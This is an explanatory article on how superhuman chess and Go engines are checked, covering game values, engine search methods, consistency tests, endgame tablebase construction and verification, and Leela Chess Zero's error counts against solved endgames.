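# Checking superhuman chess and Go programs: tablebases, solved positions and consistency tests

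## Checking the moves of a player stronger than any human

Chess and Go programs have played better than the best humans for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. Since then people have had no reliable way to judge such programs move by move. When a grandmaster disagrees with a program's move, the grandmaster is usually wrong, and nobody can tell from the board alone when the grandmaster is right.

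Researchers can check a superhuman program's answers in two ways. They can compare an answer with the correct one if somebody has computed it independently. Otherwise, they can ask the program two related questions and see whether both answers could be right.

Human opinion is weak evidence of whether a move is correct, as a move from the 2016 match shows. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators first thought AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. AlphaGo's win did not prove the move correct either, since Lee may have made mistakes afterwards and nobody has computed the position's value.

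Chess programs now grade human players instead of the other way around. After the first game of the 2026 world chess championship, the site chess.com put both players' accuracy at about 99 out of 100, according to UA.News' *Gukesh and Sindarov draw first World Championship game*. Websites commonly judge moves using the output of Stockfish, the leading chess program. A stronger program can grade a weaker one the same way, but there is no stronger program to grade the strongest one.

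### What match results can show

Match results are the obvious substitute for a human judge, and they are usually summarized as Elo ratings. The difference $D$ between two players' ratings predicts the share of points the stronger one will take, $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws make a convincing victory between top programs, yet that is only 58.5 points out of 100, or a difference of about 60 Elo. A rating also means little outside the pool of players that produced it. To place Stockfish on the human scale, a human would have to play it long enough to collect a handful of draws and wins, which the project calls almost impossible.

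A rating compares players and doesn't measure single moves. Game results can prove slightly more. Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that when programs of AlphaGo's family play against themselves, White wins some games and Black wins others. Perfect play from one starting position always leads to the same result, so at least one of these games must contain a mistake.

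The same reasoning applies to the 100 games that DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess entirely from its own games, played against Stockfish in 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 25 games as White and 3 as Black, and drew the other 72. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as experts generally believe, each of the 28 decisive games contains at least one mistake. If it is a win for White, the 75 games that White failed to win each contain one, and if it is a win for Black, 97 games do. So at least 28 games contain a mistake, whichever result is correct. The score does not show which moves were mistakes, and the draws may also contain mistakes that cancelled out.

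Newer versions continue to provide evidence of this kind. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 Elo over Stockfish 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost, according to its release notes. In a game pair, two programs play the same opening twice with colours swapped. If one program wins the pair, the same position has led to two different results, so at least one of the games contains a mistake.

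### Game value, mistakes and solved games

These arguments rest on a notion that needs a definition. In chess and Go there are two players, no chance and no hidden information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Every position in such a game has a *game value*: the result when both sides play perfectly from there on. Write +1, 0 and −1 for a win, a draw and a loss, seen from the player to move. The rules fix the value of a finished game. Any other position $s$ has the value

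$$V(s) = \max_a \left[-V(s_a)\right]$$

where $s_a$ is the position after the legal move $a$. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. Working backwards from finished games settles everything else in principle, though in chess the rules on repetition need extra bookkeeping.

A *mistake* is a move that worsens the game value, so that $-V(s_a)$ is smaller than $V(s)$. No move can improve the value, and a lost position can't get worse, so no move from a lost position is a mistake. A win in sixty moves has the same value as a win in six, so choosing the slower win is not a mistake either. Haque and colleagues use this definition when they test programs, and they exclude lost positions from the count.

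*Perfect play* never makes a mistake, and *superhuman play* beats all humans. Neither guarantees the other. AlphaZero-like programs are superhuman but still make mistakes. If a game is a draw under perfect play, a perfect player might draw with a beginner, because it could keep choosing safe moves that don't challenge the opponent.

Computing game values for a whole game is called solving it, and Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished three degrees:

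- An *ultra-weak* solution gives the value of the starting position, possibly with no idea of how to achieve it. In the board game hex a draw is impossible and an extra move never hurts, so the first player must have a winning strategy. The argument does not supply the strategy.
- A *weak* solution adds a strategy that achieves the value from the starting position.
- A *strong* solution covers every legal position. Tic-tac-toe and many chess endgames have one.

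Allis also required that the strategy run on reasonable resources. Without that condition, chess would already count as weakly solved, since a search through every possible game would find such a strategy given unlimited time.

Othello has about $10^{28}$ possible positions. Hiroki Takizawa weakly solved it in 2023, and Boing Boing's *Othello solved* (2023) reported that it is a draw with perfect play. Chess remains unsolved. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* offers only indirect evidence that chess is a draw, since it relies on the fact that the vast majority of games between programs end that way.

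Checking every move in a set of positions requires a strong solution of that set. A weak solution covers only the positions that its strategy can reach, and Heule and Rothkrantz note in *Solving games* that it need not even include the winning line after an opponent's mistake.

### How the programs choose a move

Two open-source programs that appear often in the research, Leela Chess Zero (Leela) and KataGo, are modeled on AlphaZero. Leela runs on computing time donated by volunteers, and Haque (2021) notes that by 2020 it had passed AlphaZero's published strength in chess. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, extends AlphaZero's design by predicting the final score and who will own each point on the board.

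Both rely on a neural network with two outputs. The *policy network* gives each legal move $a$ a probability $p_a$. The *value network* gives the position a number $v$ between −1 and +1. (They are usually two branches of one network, despite the names.) In AlphaZero's training, the program plays against itself, records each result $z$, and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

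The first term pulls $v$ towards the actual result, the second pulls the move probabilities $p$ towards the search's move distribution $\pi$, and the third keeps the parameters small.

That search is *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS). Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down through the moves examined so far, at every step taking the move with the highest $Q+U$. Here $Q$ is the average of the evaluations found below that move. $U$ is a bonus, in its usual form

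$$U = k\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}$$

where $N$ counts visits to the position, $n_a$ counts visits to the move and $k$ is a constant. The bonus favours moves that the policy network rates highly and shrinks as the search returns to them. At the end of the walk the value network evaluates a new position, and the program works the result into the averages along the path. When the search budget runs out, it normally plays the most visited move.

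Averages react slowly to a newly found refutation. Suppose ten simulations below a move have each returned +0.4, and the eleventh finds a forced loss, scored −1. The average falls only to about +0.27, although the game value after that move is a loss. Further simulations should concentrate on the refutation and lower the average, if the search budget allows.

Stockfish examines far more positions than AlphaZero and does far less computation on each. In the 2017 match it searched 70 million positions a second against AlphaZero's 80 thousand, and Stockfish 18 can exceed 500 million on the best hardware. A small network called NNUE, built to run fast on an ordinary processor, evaluates the positions where the search stops.

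Stockfish's search uses *alpha-beta*, a faster way to apply the rule that each side picks the move best for itself. Suppose White has one move that secures +0.5, and the first Black reply examined to a second move already holds White to −0.3. The program can drop the second move without looking at Black's other replies, since Black will do at least that well. This shortcut doesn't change the result, but Stockfish also discards or shortens lines that merely look unpromising. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per turn out of the 20 to 40 usually available. According to the project's FAQ, this makes it miss some short checkmates that a full search would find sooner.

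In an ordinary middlegame, both kinds of program base their answers on network estimates of positions far from the end of the game. An *exact solver* instead follows every relevant line to a known result, which proves the game value.

### What an evaluation estimates

An *evaluation* is the number that a program attaches to a position. The training formula for AlphaZero's evaluation, $v$, suggests reading such numbers as estimates of the average result of games that the program plays against itself. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes Leela's evaluation as the expected outcome under optimal play. That can't be literally right, because optimal play from a given position has a single outcome, so the only correct numbers would be −1, 0 and +1.

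A position can be a draw with perfect play but awkward for Black to defend. If White wins 35% of games from such a position, draws 60% and loses 5%, White's expected score is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.3, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. An evaluation of +0.3 is then an excellent forecast, even though the game value is 0. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, Leela's value output covers win, draw and loss separately.

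Stockfish gives its evaluations in pawns or *centipawns* (hundredths of a pawn), but the unit now has little connection to the value of a pawn. Under a change recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equal copy of Stockfish at a set time limit. Before the change, the evaluation that corresponded to a 50% chance had risen from 113 centipawns in June 2020 to 167 in July 2022.

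The developers still have to refit the scale as the program improves. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records a refit on about two million games that put the new +1.00 roughly where the old scale had +0.78. A refit like this can raise a position's displayed evaluation by about a quarter even though its game value does not change.

### Two ways to find an error

Software engineers faced the same difficulty long before programs became superhuman. In their terms, a *test oracle* is a procedure that decides whether an output is correct, and the *oracle problem* is the lack of a practical one. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that computes sines, where few people can say whether −0.5365 is the right output for sin(12).

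In games, an *oracle* is a source that gives the correct answer for every case it covers. The main example is endgame tablebases, which list the game value of every chess position with a few pieces. Exact solvers serve a similar purpose for certain Go endgames. To check a program, the tester gives it a position the oracle covers and looks up whether its chosen move keeps the game value. A failure identifies the exact position and move, but the method works only on positions the oracle covers.

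A consistency check needs no oracle. For example, sin(x) = sin(π − x), so a tester can run a program that computes sines on 12 and on π − 12 and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding allows, the program has a bug, even if the tester doesn't know the correct value of either sine. This technique is called *metamorphic testing*, and T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 1998. The relation can also be an inequality, such as the rule that a search engine should not report more results after the user adds a keyword to a query.

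Fluri and colleagues, who applied the idea to Leela among other systems, give the general form. A *consistency rule* consists of a relation $P$ between inputs and a relation $Q$ between answers, such that

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow Q(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

holds for the correct answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$. The tester picks inputs that satisfy $P$ and checks whether the program's outputs satisfy $Q$. If they do not, at least one output is wrong. A person has to be able to verify $P$ and $Q$, and that is much easier than evaluating a position. In chess, for instance, $P$ might be "these two positions are mirror images, left to right, and neither side can castle any more", with $Q$ "their values are equal".

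Suppose a program evaluates two such positions at +0.6 and −0.2. The positions share one true value $y$, and nobody needs to know it. If $y$ is +0.6, the second evaluation is off by 0.8. If $y$ is −0.2, the first one is. The program comes off best if $y$ lies exactly halfway, at +0.2, and even then both evaluations are off by 0.4. In general, for evaluations $a$ and $b$ with a gap $d = |a-b|$, the triangle inequality gives

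$$d \le |a-y| + |y-b|$$

The two errors add up to at least $d$, so the larger is at least $d/2$. The derivation does not show which evaluation has the larger error.

The true value here could mean either the game value or the expected result of the program's games against itself. If it is the game value, the bound adds little, because +0.6 on its own is already at least 0.4 away from each of −1, 0 and +1. If it is the expected result, the two positions might not share it, because a program that plays mirror-image positions differently may score better in one than in the other. Both forecasts could then be accurate, and the fault would lie in the program's moves. Different average results from equivalent positions mean that at least one game ended in a result other than the common game value, and that game contains a mistake.

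A test is *sound* if everything it flags is an error, and *complete* if it flags every error. A consistency check based on a rule that always holds is sound, but not necessarily complete. For example, a program that evaluated every position at 0 would satisfy every rule about equivalent positions but would not help a chess player.

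## Endgame tablebases: how perfect play is computed and what it covers

Once a chess game is down to a few pieces, a tester can look up the correct answer in an endgame tablebase. Researchers have used this method to count mistakes by Leela and Stockfish.

Such a count is only as reliable as the table it uses. The largest complete set of tables covers hundreds of trillions of positions, which is too many for people to read through, and no human could judge the hardest entries. The tables can be trusted because a simple rule connects each entry to the entries one move later, and a computer can check that rule for every entry.

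### Working backwards from checkmate

Richard Bellman proposed the method, called *retrograde analysis*, for chess and checkers in 1965. Hurd and Haworth's *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* traces the first computed tables to Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis.

The endgame of king and rook against king is small enough to follow. In this example, White has the rook, and we count distances in half-moves (one move by one player).

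1. List every position. The three pieces can stand on the board in 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways, and either player may be to move. Strike out illegal positions, such as those with the kings on adjacent squares.
2. Mark every checkmate as lost in 0 for Black.
3. Mark as won in 1 every position in which White has a move to a position lost in 0.
4. Mark as lost in 2 every unmarked position in which Black has at least one legal move and every legal move leads to a position that White has won.
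5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for wins in 3, losses in 4 and so on, until a round marks nothing new.
6. Call all the remaining positions draws.

In one example, White has a king on b6 and a rook on h1, and Black has only a king, on a8. If it is White's move, the rook gives checkmate on h8, so the position is won in 1. If it is Black's move, the king can only go to b8, and the rook then mates on h8, so the position is lost in 2. If White's king is on c6 instead and it is White's move, White has no immediate checkmate. But the king can move to b6 and reach the position that is lost in 2 for Black, so this position is won in 3.

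Ronald de Man, who wrote the generator for the widely used Syzygy tablebases, describes a shortcut for step 4 under his forum name, syzygy, in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*. In each round, his program collects only the positions one half-move before a newly found win, rather than searching all of Black's positions, because only these can have become losses. It then checks which of them are losses.

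Black can draw by capturing an undefended rook or by stalemate. A capture leaves only the two kings, which is a different ending, so the program needs the result of that ending first. Promotion also leads to a different ending, so a table for an ending with a pawn depends on the tables for the endings in which the pawn has become a queen, rook, bishop or knight.

Bain and van Hoff (1994), in *Chess Endgame Database for White King and Rook against Black King (KRK)*, published the half of this table in which Black is to move. It has only 28,056 positions, because in an ending without pawns a rotated or reflected position has the same value and doesn't need its own entry. The longest wins take 16 full moves. The description in a later copy, *Chess (King-Rook vs. King) data set*, wrongly defines "draw" as a game that takes White more than sixteen turns to win. No such wins exist in this ending,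 though the entries themselves are fine.

### Three ways to measure the distance to a win

A table that gave only wins, draws and losses would not be enough to win a game. A player could move from one won position to another forever without getting any closer to checkmate. Tables therefore store a distance as well, and Lichess' *Op1*, the announcement of a large new tablebase on the free chess site Lichess, defines three:

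- *Distance to mate* (DTM) is the number of moves to checkmate.
- *Distance to conversion* (DTC) is the number of moves to checkmate, to a capture that keeps the win, or to a promotion that keeps the win.
- *Distance to zeroing* under the 50-move rule (DTZ50) is the number of moves to checkmate, to a capture that keeps the win, or to any pawn move that keeps the win.

In king and rook against king, all three measures are equal, because White has nothing to capture and no pawn to move. In other endings they can differ a lot. The longest known mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves and starts with a queen and pawn against rook, bishop and knight. White promotes the pawn to a knight after six moves, and the difficulty lies in the ending that follows. ChessBase (2022) reported that Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who has computed endgame tables for two decades, prefers DTC because it doesn't lengthen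 a record with moves that only lead into the difficult part.

The third measure exists because tournament players may claim a draw if fifty moves by each side have passed without a capture or a pawn move. Either of these "zeroes" the count. The Syzygy tables use DTZ50, and revoof notes in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* that it can suggest unintuitive moves but preserves the best result available under the rule. In one seven-piece position, the defender can hold out for 1,034 half-moves (517 full moves) before the attacker makes a winning capture, so the position would be a win without the fifty-move rule but is a draw under it. Chess programmers call such positions *cursed wins*.

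A tester has to decide whether the 50-move rule applies before calling a move a mistake. Under that rule, the value of a position also depends on how many moves have been played since the last capture or pawn move, which a diagram doesn't show.

### Why agreement at every position is a proof

Suppose somebody hands over a finished table without explaining how they made it. Each position has one of three labels, seen from the player to move: won in $n$ half-moves, lost in $n$ half-moves, or drawn. A checking program can compare each label with the labels one half-move later, using these conditions:

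- A position has the label "lost in 0" exactly when it is checkmate.
- If the label is "lost in $n$" with $n$ above 0, the player has at least one legal move, and every legal move leads to a position "won in $m$" for the opponent, with $m < n$.
- If the label is "won in $n$", at least one move leads to a position "lost in $m$" for the opponent, with $m < n$.
- If the label is "drawn", no move leads to a position with a "lost" label. The position is either stalemate or has at least one move to another "drawn" position.

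If every position passes, every label gives the true game value.

The proof for wins and losses is by induction on $n$. A position labelled "lost in 0" is checkmate, so that label is right. Assume that all win and loss labels with distances below $n$ are right. From a position labelled "won in $n$", the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, so the label is right. From a position labelled "lost in $n$", every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, so that label is also right.

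Draws need a different argument because they have no distance. A player in a "drawn" position can always move to another "drawn" position, unless the game has already ended in stalemate. No reply by the opponent then leads to a position that is lost for the player, so the player next faces either another "drawn" position or a won one. Both sides can play this way, so neither can be forced to lose, and the game value is a draw.

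The proof fails without the distances. With only the two kings on the board, for example, one could label every position with White to move "won" and every position with Black to move "lost". White always has a move to a "lost" position, and all of Black's moves lead to "won" positions, so the labels are consistent with each other. Yet every label is wrong, because a bare king can't give checkmate. No valid distances could be assigned to these labels, because the distances would have to decrease until they reached a checkmate, and there is none to reach.

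The proof needs one extra step for DTC and DTZ tables, because their count restarts after a conversion or a pawn move. These events can happen only a limited number of times, since there are only so many pieces to capture and pawns only move forwards. The proof can therefore cover endings with fewer pieces and positions with further-advanced pawns first, then apply the same induction to the moves in between.

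Like the test on mirror-image positions, this check compares answers with one another. Unlike that test, it is complete as well as sound, so if any label gives the wrong value, at least one position must fail.

Checking a sample gives no such guarantee, because wrong labels spread. Suppose a generator labels a position "drawn" although promoting to a knight would win. It then uses that wrong label to compute the labels of earlier positions. Those labels are consistent with the ones they were computed from, so a whole region of the table can be wrong while only one position fails the check. A random sample would almost certainly miss that position.

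### How tables have gone wrong

The proof holds only if the checking program applies the rules of chess correctly and reads the right files. Eugene Nalimov ran a separate check on each table in his widely used set, but according to Hurd and Haworth, the checker shared 80% of its code with the generator. A bug in the shared code could have produced a wrong entry and also caused the checker to miss it. When Hurd and Haworth wrote, nobody had found an error in Nalimov's tables.

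Other tables did contain errors. A generator called FEG overlooked checkmates in endings where the longest forced win is mate in one, such as king and two knights against king. The bug affected seven four-piece tables, 35 five-piece tables and many of the six-piece tables that Bourzutschky had made with FEG before he spotted it. An early table by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, for queen and pawn against queen, was correct only if promotion was limited to queens.

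Jonathan Schaeffer's team, which built endgame tables for checkers, ran into faulty processors, memory and disks. The team also noted that checking one ending by itself can't detect values wrongly copied from the smaller endings it leads to. When the team compared its tables with a completely independent computation, it found errors in both.

In *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, Joe Hurd replaced the ordinary checking program with a formal proof for small endings. He wrote the rules of chess, without pawns and castling, as about 60 definitions in HOL4, a theorem prover that accepts a statement only if each step of its proof follows by the rules of logic. He then proved the set of checkmates correct and used each set of positions to prove the next one, further from mate. One resulting theorem is that the longest win with king and rook against king and bishop takes 29 moves.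 His numbers agree with those in Nalimov's tablebases. The method covers only pawnless endings with up to four pieces, because larger sets of positions don't compress well enough.

The best available test for larger tables is to compute them twice with different programs. De Man's statistics match Bourzutschky's for an eight-piece ending with four knights against two rooks, but differ for five knights against a queen. Later in the same forum thread, in June 2026, de Man reported 99,652,226,015 positions in which White is to move and wins. Bourzutschky had counted 459 more, although both had the same number of legal positions. De Man called the discrepancy "very annoying" and could not explain it.

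At least one of the two counts must be wrong, but the comparison does not show which. If the tables differ in only those 459 positions, comparing them on a random sample of a million of the 108 billion legal positions with White to move would have less than half a percent chance of finding a difference.

### Seven pieces complete, eight in part

Chess players count the two kings when they speak of a "seven-piece" table. De Man and Bojun Guo completed the seven-piece Syzygy set in 2018, after five months of computing on two machines, one of which had more than a terabyte of memory. Each additional piece makes the next set far larger:

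| Pieces | Separate tables | Legal positions | Size in Syzygy format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3.7 × 10⁵ | 26 kB |
| 4 | 30 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 4.3 MB |
| 5 | 110 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1 GB |
| 6 | 365 | 3.8 × 10¹² | 160 GB |
| 7 | 1,001 | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 2,520 | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5–2 PB (estimate) |

The seven-piece set takes about 0.35 bits per position, according to revoof's calculation. The average can be below one bit because results are often predictable and long runs of equal entries compress well.

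There are roughly 90 times as many positions with eight pieces as with seven. Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas, a developer at Lichess, found a useful subset of the eight-piece positions that they could solve separately. Lichess announced their 63 TiB tablebase, called Op1, in February 2026, after it had been online for a while as "experimental". The two lacked a fast enough connection between the United States and Europe, so they shipped Bourzutschky's tables across the Atlantic on three hard drives.

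Op1 covers positions with at least one *opposing pair*, meaning a white pawn and a black pawn facing each other on the same file. A white pawn on a2 and a black pawn on a7 count, even though they are far apart. Neither pawn can get past the other to promote unless there is a capture first. Each file allows 15 such pairs, which makes 120 on the whole board, compared with 48 × 47 = 2,256 ways to place one white and one black pawn without this restriction.

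Eight-piece positions with an opposing pair of pawns can be solved without tables for any other eight-piece positions. When the pair are the only pawns, a move without a capture leaves them in place, and a capture leads to a seven-piece position whose value is already known. A third pawn may promote, but the opposing pair is still there, so the new position belongs to the tables already built for the pair alone. The builders could keep adding pawns in this way, up to six. This order also satisfies the proof's requirement that every legal move lead to a position with a known label.

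Ordinary endings with pawns depend on many other tables because the pawns can promote. Lichess reports that computing king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn requires 175 eight-piece tables to cover all sequences of promotions. If pawns could only become queens, it would require just 8. Players nearly always choose a queen, but sometimes a new queen leaves the opponent in stalemate while a rook would win, and the 549-move mate depends on a promotion to a knight. A table without these other promotions would contain wrong values, and retrograde analysis would carry them back to earlier positions.

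Op1 has about 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions. These are only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but they include about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in actual games, because a game starts with eight opposing pawn pairs and at least one often survives. The tables leave out lopsided endings where one side has only a king and a pawn.

### The rest of the eight-piece endings

Nobody has a complete eight-piece set as of late 2026. In May 2026, de Man published a generator that can in principle produce one on ordinary hardware by keeping most of the intermediate data on disk. His first table covered six knights against a bare king. The next, four knights against two rooks, took about 5 hours and 40 minutes, but its repeated pieces make it 48 times smaller than a table whose pieces all differ. He estimated about 12 days for each of the largest pawnless tables and perhaps a month for the largest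 tables with one pawn.

There are 792 tables with exactly one pawn. If each took a month, a single computer would need 66 years for these alone. Many computers could share the work, and another participant in the thread estimated that finishing within a year would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Someone would then have to store about two petabytes, roughly a hundred times the size of the seven-piece set. Urban Koistinen, who has proposed computing the tables himself, said he could afford to host them.

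De Man doesn't expect the full set of eight-piece tablebases before the end of 2030, and Lichess doesn't expect it soon. Retrograde analysis works the same way with eight pieces, and neither source cites an obstacle in the method. The remaining problems are time, storage and money.

### A disputed move from 1984

The partial table already covers one of the most famous endings in chess, from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Karpov won with a knight and three pawns against Kasparov's bishop and one pawn. Analysts spent about thirty years trying to determine whether Kasparov could have saved the game at move 66.

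He could, by moving the bishop into the corner with 66...Bh1. Every other move loses. FinalGen, which Pedro Pérez Romero developed in 2012, was the first program that could settle the question. However, it has to compute each such position from scratch and accepts only one piece per side besides the king and pawns. White's pawn on b4 and Black's on b5 form an opposing pair, so Op1 includes the ending, and anyone can now look up the answer, which confirms FinalGen's result.

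For testing programs, the position is a draw, 66...Bh1 keeps the draw, and every other move is a mistake. These verdicts don't depend on a grandmaster's opinion of the bishop's placement or an engine's evaluation of +1.5. Likewise, the table shows a win for White in an ending that Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew in 1976, though the win is hard to find even with a strong program's help.

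### What the tables leave out

The tables assume that neither side can castle. This rarely matters, because the kings and rooks have nearly always moved by the time so few pieces remain. Positions with castling rights make up less than 0.2% of the eight-piece total. Hurd and Haworth cite a chess historian's finding that no known game had reached move 49 with castling rights intact, though composed puzzles sometimes depend on late castling.

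Some tables also include positions that could never occur in a game. De Man's longest win with four knights against two rooks begins with two knights giving check at the same time, which no legal last move could have produced. He kept such positions so that his counts would be comparable with Bourzutschky's. Their values are correct, but a tester who draws positions at random from a table may be testing a program on some that no game can reach.

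The far larger gap is the middlegame. Bourzutschky and Fiekas have solved some nine-piece positions with two opposing pairs of pawns, where any capture leads into Op1, but the tables cover nothing beyond that. A game starts with 32 pieces, so players must make 25 captures before the complete seven-piece tables apply, and they have usually made most of the decisions that matter by then.

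## Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish measured against solved chess positions

In *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), Haque, Wei and Müller used tablebases to grade Leela's choices in 20.7 million endgame positions. A strong network made a mistake in about one position in 435 without search, and in about one in 230,000 with 1,600 simulations before each move.

### Mistakes with three and four pieces

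The University of Alberta researchers chose nine endings. In three, a king and one other piece face a bare king, and in the other six, each side has a king and one other piece. The researchers generated every legal position, counted mirror images as one, and kept only positions where at least one legal move preserves a win or a draw and at least one other does not.

They tested two networks from the same training run. The strong one was the best in its series up to May 2021, and the weak one had received only 60 updates from random play. Each network played first without search, choosing the move its policy gave the highest probability, and then with MCTS. The table gives the number of mistakes. The column for 1,600 simulations comes from Haque's longer thesis of the same title.

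| Ending (kings omitted) | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 400 simulations | Strong, no search | Strong, 400 | Strong, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-piece endings | 54,031 | 568 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
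| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
| Total | 20,687,264 | 2,062,448 | 171,949 | 47,586 | 714 | 89 |

With queen against rook, for example, the strong network alone made 4,011 mistakes in 1,579,833 positions, and 400 simulations reduced them to 46.

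Across all nine endings combined, training reduced mistakes more than search did. The weak network made about 80,000 mistakes with 1,600 simulations, while the strong network made 47,586 without any. In queen against rook, however, the weak network with 400 simulations did slightly better than the strong network without search.

These counts are more reliable than the paper's separate error rates for won and drawn positions. For pawn against rook, the paper lists an error rate of 0.41% in won positions with 400 simulations. There were only 196 mistakes in that ending altogether, so the rate could be right only if fewer than 1% of the positions were wins, but the side with the rook usually wins this ending.

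Haque and colleagues tested a single move from each position, so they did not measure how often Leela would keep a win on every move but still draw under the 50-move rule.

### Rare positions and long wins

The researchers sorted positions by *decision depth* to find out where the mistakes occurred. In a won position, this is the number of half-moves to checkmate with best play. In a drawn position where some moves lose, it is the number of half-moves to checkmate after the losing move that delays checkmate longest.

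Haque gives an example with a king and queen on each side. Black is in check and has five legal moves. Two are king moves that keep the draw. The other three block the check with the queen but lose it, and the distances to checkmate are 15, 15 and 17 half-moves. The decision depth is 17.

Without search, the strong network's error rate was highest at the decision depths with the fewest positions, including some shallow depths, where the game is only a few moves from its end. One might have expected the rate to rise with depth.

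A plausible reason is that the network learned from games against itself, in which unusual kinds of position probably came up less often. The researchers have not confirmed this, because they counted positions in the tablebase, not in the training games. Drawn positions with queen against rook fit the explanation. They make up only about 3.4% of that ending, and the network alone went wrong in 2% of those tested, compared with 0.15% of the wins.

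When Leela searched with 400 simulations, it corrected its mistakes at shallow depths in most endings, whether or not the positions were rare. The remaining mistakes were mostly at greater depths, and the number of positions at a given depth no longer predicted the error rate.

The first move of a long win isn't always hard to find. In the ending of queen and rook against queen, the longest win takes 131 half-moves. White's king has four moves in that position, of which two win, one draws and one loses. The policy network gave the highest probability to a winning move, and the search never ranked another move above it.

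### Search can repair a wrong move or abandon a right one

Two of the positions that Haque and colleagues followed through the search show how searching can help or harm. In the first, White has a king on a7 and a queen on d3, Black has a king on c6 and a queen on h1, and it is Black's move. Moving the queen to g1 wins, while moving it to a1 only draws.

The policy network slightly preferred the wrong move, with a probability of 0.1065 for a1 and 0.0974 for g1. The value network rated the position at 0.3477 after the move to g1 and at 0.0067 after the move to a1. In MCTS each simulation follows the move with the highest $Q+U$. Suppose that ten simulations have taken place, that each of the two moves has had one of them, and that the constant $k$ in the bonus is 2. Then

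$$Q+U \approx 0.348 + 0.308 = 0.656 \quad \text{for g1}$$

$$Q+U \approx 0.007 + 0.337 = 0.344 \quad \text{for a1}$$

The value network gave the winning move an advantage of 0.34, which outweighed the policy's 0.03 advantage for the wrong move, so Leela switched to the winning move after a few simulations.

The other position is a pawn race with White to move. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Advancing the pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The policy network correctly favored the pawn move, with 0.3563 against 0.348 for the king move. But the value network wrongly favored the king move, with 0.1457 against 0.1053 for the pawn move. With the same $k$, and when each move has received one of four visits, the pawn move scores about 0.82 and the king move about 0.84. The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, so the search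 relied increasingly on the wrong value estimates. With 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations, Leela played the king move and missed the win.

A person can follow the winning line. Both pawns run, and each side gets a new queen on its fifth move. White then checks on d3 and c3, and the Black king goes to c1 and d1. Next White's queen gives check from a1, along the first rank. The Black king stands between the two queens, so when it steps aside, White takes Black's queen. (If the king goes back to b1 after the check on c3, White mates at once on b2.)

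The value network rated most of this line as close to a draw and rated it as a win only at the check from a1, 15 half-moves after the starting position. At around 1,500 simulations, the winning pawn move began to receive more visits. At 2,200, its average evaluation jumped because the search had started to reach positions where Black loses the queen. Leela normally plays the most visited move, and the pawn move became the most visited only at about 2,700 simulations.

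Such reversals were rare. Haque lists 19 four-piece positions in which the policy was right and the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations were all wrong. The worst case Haque traces in detail is a five-piece position with queen and rook against queen. Leela chose a winning move for the first 36 simulations, then switched to moves that only draw, and returned to a winning move only after 80,187 simulations.

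These search budgets are tiny by tournament standards. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) puts Leela's average speed in the final of a March 2021 computer tournament at about 140,000 positions a second. At that speed, 2,700 simulations take 0.02 seconds and 80,187 take a little over half a second. The experiments therefore measured what the networks had learned and how quickly search corrects their mistakes, but not how often Leela goes wrong in a serious game.

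### One ending with five pieces

For a harder test, Haque took a random 1% of the positions with queen and rook against queen. After she removed the illegal positions and those in which no mistake was possible, 830,716 remained. The strong network made these errors:

| Simulations | Won positions | Drawn positions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.137% | 5.186% | 1.857% |
| 400 | 0.040% | 0.297% | 0.086% |
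| 800 | 0.025% | 0.170% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0.011% | 0.105% | 0.028% |

With 1,600 simulations, Leela still made mistakes in about 230 of the sampled positions, which suggests mistakes in about 23,000 positions in the whole ending. In the four-piece endings, the error rate with the same number of simulations was 0.0004%.

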